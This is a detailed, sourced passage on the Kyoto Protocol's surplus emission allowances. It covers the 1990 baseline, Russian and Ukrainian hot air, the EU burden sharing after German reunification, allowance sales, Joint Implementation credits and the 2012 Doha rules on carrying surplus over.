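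| Belgium | −7.5% | +4 |
| Netherlands | −6% | +21 |
| Finland | 0% | +28 |
| Italy | −6.5% | +39 |
| Sweden | +4% | +43 |
| Ireland | +13% | +58 |
| Portugal | +27% | +105 |
| Greece | +25% | +177 |
| France | 0% | +226 |
| Spain | +15% | +333 |

Germany gave up three quarters of the allowances that changed hands. Portugal and Greece got the most generous percentage targets, but Spain gained more allowances than the two combined because it emitted far more to begin with. France gained the second most because it already made most of its electricity in nuclear plants and had little coal power to replace, not because it was a poor country that needed room to catch up.

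The German windfall stayed in the Kyoto system when the target was shared out in this way. The bloc still received 92 per cent of a base-year total that included East Germany, so each allowance Germany gave up went to another member. By 2000, reunification and Britain's gains from gas and nuclear power had together cut annual emissions by 186 million tonnes, which is 4.4 per cent of the bloc's base-year emissions and more than half of the 8 per cent cut it had promised.

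EU emissions in 2000 were 3.5 per cent below their 1990 level, so without these two changes they would have risen slightly. Agence Europe reported that the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, nevertheless attributed the progress mainly to the efforts of Germany, Britain, Finland, Sweden and France.

### How much of the gain Germany kept

Germany and Russia used the same base year, so the difference between them lies in the target. The conversion used above for Hungary and Poland can be applied to both, with 1995 as the year of comparison because it came after the worst of the collapse. Germany's target becomes $0.79 \times 1{,}237 / 1{,}069 = 0.91$, a cut of about 9 per cent from 1995, which is close to the 8 per cent cut the EU as a whole had promised from 1990. Russia's becomes $1.00 \times 3{,}323 / 2{,}199 = 1.51$, so Russia could have emitted about 50 per cent more than it did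 in 1995. To match Germany, Russia would have needed a target of about 60 per cent of 1990. A strict target can therefore have much the same effect as a later baseline, and the size of a windfall depends on both.

It is harder to say how much of its gain Germany gave up, because that depends on the target it would have accepted without reunification. If the effect of reunification stayed at its 2000 level, the gain was 113 million tonnes a year, or 565 million over the commitment period. If Germany would otherwise have accepted a 92 per cent target, it gave up 801 million tonnes, more than the whole gain. Attributing the entire fall in eastern carbon dioxide emissions up to 1995 to reunification raises the gain to about 716 million tonnes, which is still less than Germany gave up.

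But 92 per cent may be the wrong comparison for a rich country. Austria accepted 87 per cent and Denmark 79 per cent, and neither had a collapsing region in its baseline. If Germany would have accepted Austria's target without reunification, then reunification lowered its target by 8 percentage points. That took away 493 million allowances, or 87 per cent of the gain. If it would have accepted Denmark's, it kept the whole gain. Since reunification was the main argument for the German figure, Germany probably gave up most of the gain.

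Germany had no surplus under the definition used here. Without any policy, its emissions would have been about 92 per cent of the 1990 level, well above its target, so it had to cut roughly 800 million tonnes over the five years. *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman, 2005) cited a 1999 forecast that Germany would still be a seller of allowances. Germany's own earlier projections also showed it beating the target by a wide margin, but the ones it presented in June 2003 showed it slightly off track, according to the European Commission.

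Germany's Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) reported that the country's emissions averaged 23.6 per cent below the base year in 2008–2012. That was 2.6 percentage points beyond its 21 per cent target, which left a surplus of 160 million tonnes over the five years, or 3 per cent of Germany's allowances. Russia, by comparison, had a third of its allowances left over.

The German government probably held more unused allowances than that. Power stations and large factories had their own limit under the EU's emissions trading system, a separate market for companies, and could buy permits abroad if they exceeded it. In the rest of the economy, emissions in 2008–2011 were below target by 4.3 per cent of base-year emissions, according to the European Environment Agency. At that rate, the government would have about 265 million spare allowances over five years, plus about 50 million from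 forests.

Carbon Market Watch (2013) quoted a higher estimate, 0.5 billion, from the analysis firm Point Carbon. It dates from 2012, before the final emissions figures were available, and looks too high. In December 2015 Germany, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that they had cancelled or would cancel a combined 634.9 million surplus units (Government of Sweden, *Five EU Member States decide to cancel surplus of Kyoto Protocol units*, 2015).

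By the European Commission's count, the fifteen countries emitted 18.8 billion tonnes in 2008–2012, 11.7 per cent below the base year. That was about 800 million tonnes under their joint limit. If reunification and Britain's gains from gas and nuclear power still reduced emissions by as much as they had in 2000, they cut the bloc's total by about 930 million tonnes over the period. Without them, the bloc would have exceeded its limit by about 130 million tonnes, less than 1 per cent, and would have had to cover the excess with forest or project credits, or with allowances bought from countries such as Russia.

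## Was the surplus unearned, and why did other countries accept it?

The Russian and Ukrainian surplus did not result from climate policy. The countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol knew that Russia and Ukraine had far more allowances than emissions, but most treated the 1990 baseline as settled and expected the former Soviet economies to recover. Countries that planned to buy allowances would also benefit from a cheap supply.

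### Why 1990

Governments started using 1990 as a baseline before the Soviet economy collapsed. In 1988 a conference in Toronto had called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall 20 per cent below their 1988 level by 2005, according to All Our Yesterdays, a blog on climate history. On 29 October 1990 the European Community's ministers endorsed the goal of holding emissions in 2000 at the 1990 level. The Official Journal of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994) records that they repeated the goal when they signed the climate convention.

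Negotiators agreed on the convention in New York on 9 May 1992. Four days later a British minister told Parliament that the convention would commit developed countries to measures aimed at returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 (Hansard (1992)). At that point 1990 was simply a recent year. *The Quagmire of Baseline Years* (Climate Action Network, 2009) adds that it was also the year when talks on the convention began and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisers, issued its first report.

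When the Kyoto talks started in 1995, most countries' proposals kept the convention's base year of 1990. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, a history of the text written for the UNFCCC, found that 1990 "was never seriously challenged". Canada, Iceland and Norway wanted the option of averaging several years, and a 1997 draft included 1988 to 1992 as a possible baseline. Negotiators dropped the idea in October of that year, partly because data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan later tried to introduce 1995 as a baseline. The chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, was reluctant because he feared starting a dispute over one of the few points on which nearly everyone agreed.

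The averaging proposal would have changed little. If Russia emitted about as much in 1988 and 1989 as in 1990, its average for the five years was about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Using that average as the baseline would have removed roughly 0.8 billion of its 5.5 billion surplus allowances.

Negotiators did accept 1995 as a baseline for the fluorine-based gases, but a later baseline can penalize countries that cut emissions early. The United States proposed 1995 on 8 December 1997, three days before the treaty's adoption, mainly to accommodate Japan. Norway objected because it had cut its emissions of these gases between 1990 and 1995, so the later year would have given it a smaller allowance. The compromise let each country choose 1990 or 1995.

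### What the negotiators knew

Batruch (1998), in *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries*, writes that by 1997 it was common knowledge that Russian and Ukrainian emissions were almost 30 per cent below their 1990 level. Aldrich and Koerner likewise write that Russian officials and foreign negotiators knew well that Russia would receive surplus allowances. If anything, the negotiators underestimated the gap, since later inventories put Russia's 1997 emissions about 39 per cent below 1990.

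The negotiators were less sure how long the gap would last. Batruch, who interviewed a researcher present at the talks, writes that people in Kyoto generally believed the downturn was temporary and expected some recovery before 2008. Her source called the extra allowances a "safety margin". On this view, the negotiators gave Russia and Ukraine room to grow and accepted that some of it might go unused.

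They also had a chance to make the margin smaller. Estrada asked the industrialised countries to send him their targets by 3 p.m. on 9 December. He received no new official figures, so he drew up his own list from earlier pledges and what he knew of their latest positions. Depledge reports that Estrada's list gave Russia and Ukraine 95 per cent of 1990 emissions. The final treaty gave them 100 per cent, the stabilisation target Russia had proposed for countries like itself early in the talks.

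The last-minute change gave the two countries about 1.06 billion extra allowances over the five years, or 13 per cent of their combined surplus. They would have had the other 87 per cent under the chairman's draft.

### No effort, more emissions

Critics objected that selling the surplus would raise total emissions, because Russia was never going to emit those tonnes itself. The environmental group Bellona (2009) said the 1990 baseline was in effect a "free ride" for the former Soviet bloc.

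Paltsev (2000), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, cites US government projections that the richer industrialised countries would have to cut their emissions by 836 million tonnes of carbon a year, compared with what they would otherwise emit in 2010. The former Soviet bloc would have surplus allowances for 318 million tonnes a year to sell. By buying them, the richer countries could have met 38 per cent of their obligation without anyone cutting emissions.

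Critics can also object to the rule itself, because it gave the most allowances to the countries that had polluted the most. Batruch points out that in 1988 the economies in transition emitted 4.25 tonnes of carbon per person, while developing countries emitted 0.87. Much of the Soviet carbon came from industry too inefficient to survive market prices. A country that had wasted less fuel in 1990 would have received fewer allowances.

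### Hardship and recovery

Russia and Ukraine rejected the word "surplus". Batruch reports that they thought it natural to have the same base year as other industrialised countries, and since they expected their economies to recover, they didn't think they had received a windfall.

The equal-treatment argument is weaker than it sounds because negotiators could have set a stricter percentage target for a country with a lucky baseline, as the EU did for Germany.

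The argument from hardship is stronger. Russians lived through an economic collapse in the 1990s. Igor Bashmakov, an energy economist who advised the Kremlin, told reporters in 2009 that the country had "paid a high price for this reduction" in emissions (Bellona). Ten years earlier he had defended the tradable surplus as legitimate compensation for the decline, according to Woerdman. Russia's head of delegation told the climate talks in Bonn in 2009 that the fall in Russia's emissions had largely made up for the growth in other countries' emissions.

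That claim is arithmetically correct. Between 1990 and 2000, emissions in the economies in transition fell by about twice as much as those of the other industrialised countries rose. But Korppoo and Spencer (2009) point out in *The Dead Souls* that the benefit to the climate disappears if other countries use the surplus to cover higher emissions of their own. Russia could not fairly use the same tonne both to claim credit for offsetting other countries' emissions and to sell them the right to emit more.

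In addition, the allowances went to governments rather than to the people who lost jobs and savings in the collapse, and nothing in the treaty required governments to pass on the money from selling them. Yaroslav Movchan, Ukraine's deputy environment minister, told Batruch that Ukraine bore limited responsibility for its past emissions because a foreign authority had dictated them. If so, it is hard to see why those emissions should entitle Ukraine to more allowances than other countries.

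Economists disagreed about whether Russia's emissions would return to their 1990 level. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, argued in 2004 that Russia would have to hold its economic growth to 1.25 per cent a year to stay below that level until 2012. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) describes the reply from economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group. They calculated that even if the economy doubled in size by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 per cent of the limit, because Russian industry was using less carbon for each unit of output.

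Illarionov's critics were right. Korppoo and Spencer report that Russian emissions were still 34 per cent below the 1990 level in 2007. The request for room to grow was reasonable in 1997, when forecasters disagreed widely, but by 2004 most of the evidence was against it.

### A payment for joining

Some economists saw the surplus as a side payment, an inducement for Russia to join that the treaty never described as one. The treaty gave Russia little other reason to join, since a country that stayed out could emit as much as it liked. These economists did not try to settle whether Russia deserved the surplus.

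Let $p$ be the price of an allowance, $S$ the surplus that Russia expected and $k$ everything that joining would cost it, including the risk that fast growth would turn the surplus into a shortfall. Joining pays if

$$pS > k$$

With hindsight, this suggests that the surplus was much larger than it had to be. At $5 a tonne, Victor and colleagues' lowest price, Russia's 5.5 billion spare allowances were worth about $27 billion, while the direct costs of membership were mostly for measuring and reporting emissions. But Russia did not know $S$ in 1997. The surplus was almost zero in Victor and colleagues' fast-growing coal scenario, so a cautious Russian government had a reason to hold out for the full 1990 level.

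The surplus may also have led other countries to accept stricter targets. The United States at first offered only to stabilise its emissions. Woerdman describes a model by the economist Jan-Tjeerd Boom in which the US accepts a strict limit because it expects to buy allowances, including surplus ones, from the east. In this model, if the EU had blocked the surplus, the US would have chosen a weaker limit, and the extra American emissions could have exceeded the surplus.

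Depledge's account of the final days fits this story. Between Estrada's draft and the final text, the targets for Russia and Ukraine rose from 95 to 100 per cent, while the countries most interested in buying allowances accepted lower ones. The US went from 95 to 93, Japan from 95.5 to 94 and Canada from 95 to 94. This is only suggestive, since each of them was also under pressure for other reasons. European officials surveyed by Woerdman disliked the surplus but agreed that the US would not have accepted a reduction without it.

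Other countries could have paid Russia and still protected the climate. Paltsev summarises Christoph Böhringer's 2000 proposal to tighten the Kyoto targets by enough to cancel out the surplus and then allow free trade in allowances. In Böhringer's calculations, every country was better off than under the original targets without trade, because trade made the cuts much cheaper. Paltsev thought governments would find the stricter targets politically difficult to accept.

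In March 2001 the US withdrew from the protocol, abandoning the emissions limit that the surplus had supposedly helped to secure. Russia and Ukraine kept their allowances but lost their largest expected buyer. According to Henry and Sundstrom, estimates of Russia's yearly income from selling allowances fell from $4–35 billion in 2001 to $0.15–2 billion in 2004.

### The 55 per cent rule

The US withdrawal reduced the value of Russia's allowances but made its ratification more important. Under Article 25, the treaty could enter into force only after at least 55 members of the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The UNFCCC's published edition of the *Kyoto Protocol* includes a table of these emissions, in which the United States had 36.1 per cent of the total and Russia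 17.4 per cent.

| Countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the treaty enter into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| Both | 46.5% | No |

While the US was expected to ratify, Russia had no veto. In 2000, Paltsev concluded that Russia and Ukraine would have a reason to stay out if the EU restricted trading, but could not make a credible threat on their own. A year later, with the US no longer expected to ratify, Russia could make one. By March 2003, 105 countries had ratified, almost twice the required number, but their share of emissions was only 43.9 per cent (*Political History of the Kyoto Protocol*, 2003). Russia's 17.4 per cent would raise it to 61.3.

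The choice of 1990 therefore affected bargaining power as well as allowances, though the effect is easy to exaggerate. Between 1990 and 2000, US emissions grew by 14 per cent and Russia's fell by 39 per cent, while the industrialised countries' total fell slightly. If Article 25 had counted emissions in 2000 instead, Russia's share would have dropped to about 11 per cent, assuming carbon dioxide followed the same path as all the gases together. But the US and Russia would have had more than half of the total between them, so Russia could still have blocked the treaty.

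With the US out, the 1990 reference year made Russia the only country that could block the treaty by itself. The remaining countries could lose 8.9 percentage points and still reach the required 55 per cent, and only Russia's share was larger than that. Japan had the next largest, at 8.5 per cent. With 2000 as the reference year, the margin would have been less than 4 points, and Japan or Germany could also have blocked the treaty.

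The EU had wanted to limit sales of surplus allowances, but it dropped that demand soon after the US withdrew, to keep Canada and Japan from leaving too. Russia still did not ratify until 5 November 2004, though its prime minister had announced in September 2002 that it would.

Trade policy seems to have settled the matter. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Putin denied a formal deal but said the EU's flexibility would have a positive effect on Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic gas prices to world levels.

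Aldrich and Koerner instead attribute Russia's ratification to the 1990 baseline. Henry and Sundstrom have better evidence, including interviews in Moscow and Washington, and conclude that trade and Russia's international image mattered more than income from allowances. Russia's later behaviour supports their conclusion, since it had not sold a single allowance by September 2009.

But the baseline still mattered, because it meant that ratifying required almost nothing of Russia. Illarionov slowed the decision for two years by warning about a limit that Russia was far below. A 1995 baseline would have left Russia with no spare allowances and made his warning far more plausible. Russia might still have joined to secure the trade deal, but it would probably have demanded more in return.

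### Facts and fairness

Part of this dispute is about what counts as environmental success, and facts alone can't settle that. Woerdman distinguishes two definitions. If success means keeping total emissions within the treaty's limit, selling the surplus does no harm, but if it means refraining from legal trades that raise emissions, every sale is a failure.

He also notes that critics take the 1997 targets as given and ask how much selling surplus allowances adds to emissions, while defenders ask what targets countries would have accepted in the negotiations without the surplus. The defenders' question is factual, but nobody can rerun the talks, and the evidence that the treaty would have been weaker consists mainly of Boom's model and the views of people involved. That evidence is good enough to show that removing the surplus would not have cut emissions tonne for tonne, but not that the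 surplus led to strict enough targets to offset the emissions it allowed, especially after the US left.

The surplus was unearned in the sense that neither government cut emissions to get it. Whether it was also undeserved depends on whether hardship creates a claim to compensation, and on whether a climate treaty is the right place to provide it.

Developing countries had the most reason to ask for a similar surplus, since many were poorer than Russia and had been poor for longer. Batruch considered whether they could cite the Russian and Ukrainian surplus as a precedent when they came to accept limits themselves. She thought one of the main arguments against them was that negotiators had seen the surplus as temporary and expected a few years of economic growth to use it up. That argument lost its force when the economies grew and the surplus remained.

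## What happened to the surplus allowances?

Almost all of the surplus went unsold. By mid-2012 governments had agreed to sell 314 million allowances, about 2 per cent of the 13 billion that analysts expected to be left over, and Russia had sold none of its own. Russia and Ukraine exported a larger quantity as project credits, most of which probably represented no cut in emissions. In December 2012 governments restricted the use of what remained, and seven years later countries still held 14.1 billion unused allowances.

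### What economists predicted

Victor and colleagues predicted that Russia and Ukraine would sell their surplus rather than save it. The treaty let countries carry over unused allowances, but governments planned to negotiate new targets every five years, and a country with billions of spare allowances could expect a smaller allocation. Government departments have the same incentive to spend their budgets before the year ends.

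*The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* (Persson and Azar, 2003) reaches the opposite result by assuming that governments agree early on stricter targets for later periods. In its energy model, holders then bank allowances, and countries start cutting emissions sooner. The two predictions differ because they make different assumptions about whether holders know their next target when they decide to sell or bank. Kyoto's members settled the targets for 2013–2020 only in December 2012, the last month of the first period, so holders had to decide without knowing them.

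Holders could also try to raise the price by selling less. Victor and colleagues cited a model by MacCracken and colleagues in which Russia and Eastern Europe act together as a monopoly. The price rises from $73 to $105 per tonne of carbon, or from about $20 to $29 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Victor and colleagues called this an increase of one-third, but it is 44 per cent. The sellers' profit rises by only 10 per cent because they sell fewer allowances. If the allowances cost them nothing, profit is price times quantity, so they must sell about a quarter less than they otherwise would ($1.10 / 1.44 = 0.76$).

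These prices depended on American demand. In Victor and colleagues' middle scenario, the rich countries miss their targets by roughly 2,700 million tonnes of carbon, and North America accounts for 1,838 million of that. Without North America the shortfall is 859 million tonnes, less than the surplus Russia and Ukraine could sell. The North American figure includes Canada, which had not yet left the treaty, so demand after the US withdrawal was somewhat higher than 859 million tonnes.

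Persson and Azar also expected the price to drop substantially once the United States left, because the remaining countries could then meet their combined target. They thought Russia and Ukraine, as the dominant sellers, might push the price back up.

### Sales and prices

Trade in AAUs began in 2008. Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing commissioned by a campaign group, counted 56 deals up to the middle of 2012. Most contracts were confidential, so the briefing's volumes and prices are estimates. The table's figures for 2008 and 2010 follow from the briefing's total and its statement that 57 million AAUs were sold in the first half of 2011, more than in all of 2010.

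| Year | Allowances sold (million) | Price per allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | at least 29 | €14 in the autumn |
| 2009 | 140 | about €10 in most deals |
| 2010 | under 57 | €7–10 |
| 2011 | 68 | €4–6 late in the year |
| 2012, three deals | 20 | €2–3, then under €2 by mid-year |

At these prices, the sales brought in between €2 billion and €3.5 billion in total. Victor and colleagues' lowest estimate for the middle scenario was $22 billion for Russia and Ukraine alone.

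The Czech Republic sold a third of the surplus allowances traded, followed by Estonia and Ukraine. The EU's new member states together sold about 85 per cent. Ukraine had the second-largest surplus but completed only two deals, both in 2009. Private Japanese companies were the biggest buyers, with 37 per cent, and used the allowances to meet commitments at home. The governments of Japan and Spain came next.

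Russia, the largest holder, kept all of its surplus allowances. Point Carbon attributed this to domestic politics and expected no Russian sales before the period closed. This kept 45 per cent of the surplus off the market, as a monopolist might have done to raise the price. The price still fell by more than four-fifths, because the other holders had about 7 billion allowances, far more than anyone wanted to buy.

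The treaty's rules did little to limit the supply of surplus allowances. They required each seller to keep a reserve, so that governments would not sell allowances they would need themselves. The reserve was 90 per cent of the seller's assigned amount or five times its latest yearly emissions, whichever was lower. Russia emitted about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, so it had to keep about 11 billion allowances and could have sold the other 5.5 billion.

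Demand was much weaker than sellers had hoped. The financial crisis reduced EU emissions by 6.9 per cent between 2008 and 2009, according to Aldrich and Koerner. European power stations and factories, the largest group of carbon buyers, could not use AAUs under the EU's emissions trading system. Canada would have been about 500 million allowances short, more than all the allowances sold up to then, but it withdrew from the treaty in late 2011.

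Forecasts for Japan changed even more. Aldrich and Koerner expected it to miss its target by 350 million tonnes if emissions stayed at their 2008 level and forests absorbed nothing. Point Carbon, which counted the units Japan had already bought, expected it to finish with 430 million to spare. By then, the countries still short of allowances needed about 11.5 million in total, less than a thousandth of the surplus.

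*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final accounts that the 36 countries that took part fully would have complied as a group even without the surplus. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, by a total of about 1 per cent of the yearly emissions that the treaty capped. All 36 complied once they had counted the units they bought.

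### Green Investment Schemes

Many buyers didn't want to pay for allowances that represented no effort to cut emissions, partly because campaigners would criticise them for it. Sellers responded with Green Investment Schemes, in which the selling government promises to spend the money on cutting emissions or on other environmental projects. Victor and colleagues had proposed a similar use of the money, such as building pipelines that would let Russian gas replace coal in Asia, but Russia and the United States had opposed earmarking it. By 2001, when governments met in Marrakesh to finish the treaty's rules, Russia had changed its mind and helped to design the schemes.

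The treaty does not require or define a scheme, so each buyer and seller wrote their own terms. Aldrich and Koerner divide these schemes into "hard" and "soft". A hard scheme pays for measurable emissions cuts, sometimes one tonne for every allowance sold. Estonia, for example, used hard schemes for district heating, boiler houses, factories and public transport. A soft scheme pays into a general fund for measures such as loan guarantees or consumer incentives, without matching emissions cuts to the allowances sold.

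Whether a scheme makes up for a sale depends on the price. Suppose the seller spends the whole price $p$ on projects that cost $c$ per tonne cut. Each allowance sold then pays for

$$r = \frac{p}{c}$$

tonnes of cuts, while the buyer emits one tonne more. At a price of €10 and a cost of €20, the scheme offsets half of the buyer's extra tonne. At €2 it offsets a tenth. Some projects, such as a new boiler, continue to save fuel for decades, which raises the lifetime figure. On the other hand, each tonne cut before the end of 2012 left the seller with another spare allowance that it could sell or keep.

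Some sellers told Point Carbon in 2012 that prices were approaching a level too low to pay for credible projects. A few refused deals that might damage their schemes' reputation with European buyers.

Every sale that Point Carbon knew of came with a green investment scheme, but there is much less evidence of what the money achieved. According to Aldrich and Koerner, Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania sold allowances before they had finished setting up systems to manage the proceeds. The UN's transaction log records transfers between countries but not the contracts, so it can't be used to check whether Japan's purchases paid for green projects.

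Hungary had said it would support only hard schemes, then announced that it might use the money to ease a budget crisis. It later dropped that plan, but Aldrich and Koerner thought the episode had already harmed its reputation.

Slovakia sold 15 million allowances to a newly founded Swiss company, Interblue, for €5.05 each, when permits in the EU's market cost €15 to €20. Interblue resold them for €8 or more, making at least €44 million that Slovakia could have kept or spent on cutting emissions.

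Ukraine also had trouble with private buyers. It cancelled the two largest AAU deals anyone had agreed, for 100 million allowances with Dighton Carbon and 50 million with Tawhaki International. The government was worried about resale and the secrecy of private deals, and the head of its environmental investment agency said Ukraine would sell only to other governments. Together, the two deals were nearly half as large as all the sales Point Carbon later counted. A UN-backed database at first listed 470 million allowances sold by September 2010, but the figure dropped to about 190 million after the compilers removed these two deals and three Ukrainian ones they had counted twice.

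Ukraine sold no more allowances up to mid-2012. Point Carbon blamed political scandals and a five-month suspension from trading, which followed irregularities in Ukraine's emissions reports. Romania and Lithuania lost their trading rights in the same round of checks.

### Joint Implementation

Much more of the surplus left through Joint Implementation, a scheme under Article 6 of the treaty for projects that cut emissions in countries with targets. If a Ukrainian factory installed cleaner equipment, Ukraine could issue one credit for each tonne it judged the factory had saved, and the factory could sell the credits abroad. Ukraine had to cancel one of its own AAUs for every credit it issued, so the total number of units in the system stayed the same.

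The cancellation was supposed to deter host countries from issuing false credits. If a country with no spare allowances issues 100 credits for a project that saved nothing, it loses 100 allowances and has to cut 100 tonnes somewhere else. A country with a large surplus loses only allowances it was never going to use, while its companies make money from the credits. The buyer then emits 100 tonnes more without a matching cut anywhere else.

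European companies could use these credits, within limits, in the EU's trading system, which did not accept AAUs. Joint Implementation therefore gave surplus allowances a way into the one large carbon market that had excluded them. By March 2015 host countries had issued almost 872 million credits, nearly three times the number of AAUs sold by mid-2012.

In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined how many of these credits represented real cuts. They drew a random sample of 60 projects that reflected the mix of countries, project types and sizes. They then assessed whether each project was additional, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. To do this, they checked when the owners built the project and applied for credits, and whether the owners' claims about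 costs, barriers and common practice made sense.

The claims were not plausible for 43 per cent of the projects, which had earned 73 per cent of the credits in the sample. They were questionable for another 12 per cent of the credits and plausible for the remaining 15 per cent.

About 95 per cent of all credits came from countries with a large surplus. Multiplying the total by both shares gives $872 \times 0.73 \times 0.95 \approx 605$ million tonnes. This is in line with the study's estimate that Joint Implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

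Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements based on limited public information. A sample of 60 projects is also small for dividing credits into categories, since a few very large projects can change the result. But Kollmuss and colleagues also examined the six largest project types in detail, and those results support the same conclusion.

| Project type | Projects | Share of credits | Main countries | Environmental quality |
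|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing fires in coal waste piles | 78 | 26% | Ukraine | Low |
| Energy efficiency in industry and power | 164 | 23% | Ukraine, Russia | Questionable |
| Using gas that oil fields would have burnt off | 22 | 14% | Russia | Low |
| Gas pipelines and local networks | 32 | 10% | Mostly Ukraine | Low |
| Destroying two industrial waste gases | 4 | 7% | Mainly Russia | Questionable |
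| Removing nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants | 43 | 5% | EU | High |

The largest group of projects earned credits for removing coal from waste heaps in Ukraine so that the heaps would not catch fire. Nearly all of these projects registered in 2012, at least four years after they started, so it is unlikely that their owners started them to earn credits. Their calculations also implied that the projects produced around 30 per cent of all the coal in Ukraine. In Russia, most of the oil-field projects had run for six to nine years before an auditor looked at them.

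Host countries could either have a UN committee review projects or set their own rules and approve their own credits. The second procedure accounted for 97 per cent of credits. Project owners chose and paid their auditors, who faced no penalty for poor work under that procedure.

One auditor, Bureau Veritas, checked projects that earned 78 per cent of all credits. In the sample, 77 per cent of the projects whose plans it had approved made implausible claims, compared with 12 per cent of those approved by other auditors. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of project it audited, because its share of the business grew late in the period, when Ukraine was approving many projects.

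A surplus removed the penalty for issuing false credits, but how many a country issued also depended on its projects and on how strictly it checked them. Poland had one of the largest surpluses after Russia and Ukraine, yet Kollmuss and colleagues rated 70 per cent of its credits as high quality, compared with 97 per cent of Germany's. More than 80 per cent of the Russian and Ukrainian credits raised serious concerns.

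Host countries had issued 203 million credits by August 2012, according to Point Carbon, so more than three-quarters of the eventual total came after that. The price collapsed under this supply, falling as low as 15 cents in December 2012.

European companies used more than 560 million of the credits in the EU's trading system, and Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that this undermined the system's target by about 400 million tonnes. The effect on actual emissions is less certain and probably came later. The EU market already had too many permits, so a company that handed in a cheap credit could save one of its own permits for after 2012, and total emissions would rise only when someone used the saved permit.

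### The fight over carry-over

Carry-over was the remaining use for the surplus, and it was valuable only if governments agreed on a second commitment period. The EU's trading system had already run without carry-over in its 2005–2007 trial phase, when companies could not save permits for later use. When companies realised there were too many permits, the price fell from about €30 to almost nothing.

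Banking prevents that kind of crash by moving the excess into the next period, and Kyoto's excess was large. Pollution Solutions' *Urgent solutions needed for Russia's surplus CO2 emission rights* (2010) reports a 2010 study by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which calculated that countries' pledges for 2020 amounted to a 19 per cent cut in emissions, but only 13 per cent if they used all their spare allowances. The agency also found that putting the whole surplus on the market would push the price down to $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

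The agency set out three possible compromises. All countries could accept stricter targets, or only the surplus holders could accept them and use their old allowances solely to meet them. Alternatively, the holders could sell up to a third of the surplus and give up the rest, which the agency calculated would earn them the most money. As in the monopoly argument, limiting sales would raise the price, but a treaty rule would set the limit instead of a cartel.

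Aldrich and Koerner warned that any ban on carry-over would be risky. If governments announced one before the end of 2012, holders would sell as many allowances as they could while they were still worth something. If governments waited until afterwards, Russia and others might refuse to join the next agreement, because they had ratified Kyoto on the understanding that they could keep their allowances.

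The EU also had a technical reason to be careful. Every permit in its trading system had a matching AAU in a government account, and Point Carbon expected companies to carry about 1.5 billion spare permits into 2013. If the matching AAUs expired, governments might have had to find new ones to cover the emissions those permits allowed.

Analysts also disagreed about how much damage carry-over would do. Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)* cited a calculation that countries could avoid further climate action until 2026 by using all 13 billion allowances. Point Carbon thought the old surplus would make little difference before 2020. It expected countries' new allowances and the project credits they would use to exceed their emissions by 3.6 billion tonnes even without the old surplus, so few countries would need extra allowances. It was concerned about the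 period after 2020, when targets might finally become strict and the old allowances would still be available to weaken them.

### The Doha decision

Governments decided what to do with the surplus allowances in Doha in December 2012, on the last day of that year's climate talks. Poland, Russia and Ukraine insisted on keeping theirs. The EU could not agree on a position because Poland refused to give up about 800 million allowances. The protocol's members adopted a compromise as part of a package that also set targets for a second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020.

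Each country's unused allowances went into a separate account called the previous period surplus reserve. A country that took a target for 2013–2020 could use its own reserve, without limit, to cover any emissions above its new allocation.

A tighter limit applied to sales, as a country could buy old surplus only up to 2 per cent of the allowances it had received for the first period. Switzerland, which had received 243 million, could buy just under 5 million. All the countries together had received 57.6 billion, or about 41 billion without Russia, which had already said it would not take a new target. Even if every country except Russia had bought as much as it could, sales would have come to about 0.8 billion.

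Almost no buyers were left, because the EU, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco all declared that they would not buy surplus allowances from other countries. Point Carbon had expected only Australia and New Zealand to be short of allowances.

The third part of the decision dealt with new surplus. A new paragraph of the treaty, Article 3.7ter, compares a country's allocation for 2013–2020 with its recent emissions. If $A_2$ is the new allocation and $\bar{E}$ the country's average yearly emissions in 2008–2010, the number of allowances that the country must cancel is

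$$C = \max(0,\; A_2 - 8\bar{E})$$

The multiplier is eight because the new period lasted eight years. (A later Carbon Market Watch briefing gives the years as 2010–2012, but the article refers to the first three years of the earlier period.)

If Ukraine had taken a target of 80 per cent of its 1990 emissions, its allocation would have been $0.80 \times 920.8 \times 8$, or about 5.9 billion allowances. It was emitting roughly 400 million tonnes a year, or 3.2 billion over eight years. Under Article 3.7ter, it would have had to cancel the other 2.7 billion allowances.

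The article works like a later baseline only for countries whose emissions had fallen since 1990, which lost their excess allowances. Countries whose emissions had risen got no extra allowances, although they would have if every country had moved to a later baseline year.

Carbon Market Watch reported that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw from the second period, mainly because of this rule. They had some grounds for complaint, because the reference years included the financial crisis and so tied them to unusually low output, even by their own recent standards. The rule also stopped them from planning for the economic recovery that negotiators in Kyoto had been willing to allow for. But fifteen years after Kyoto, their emissions had still not recovered.

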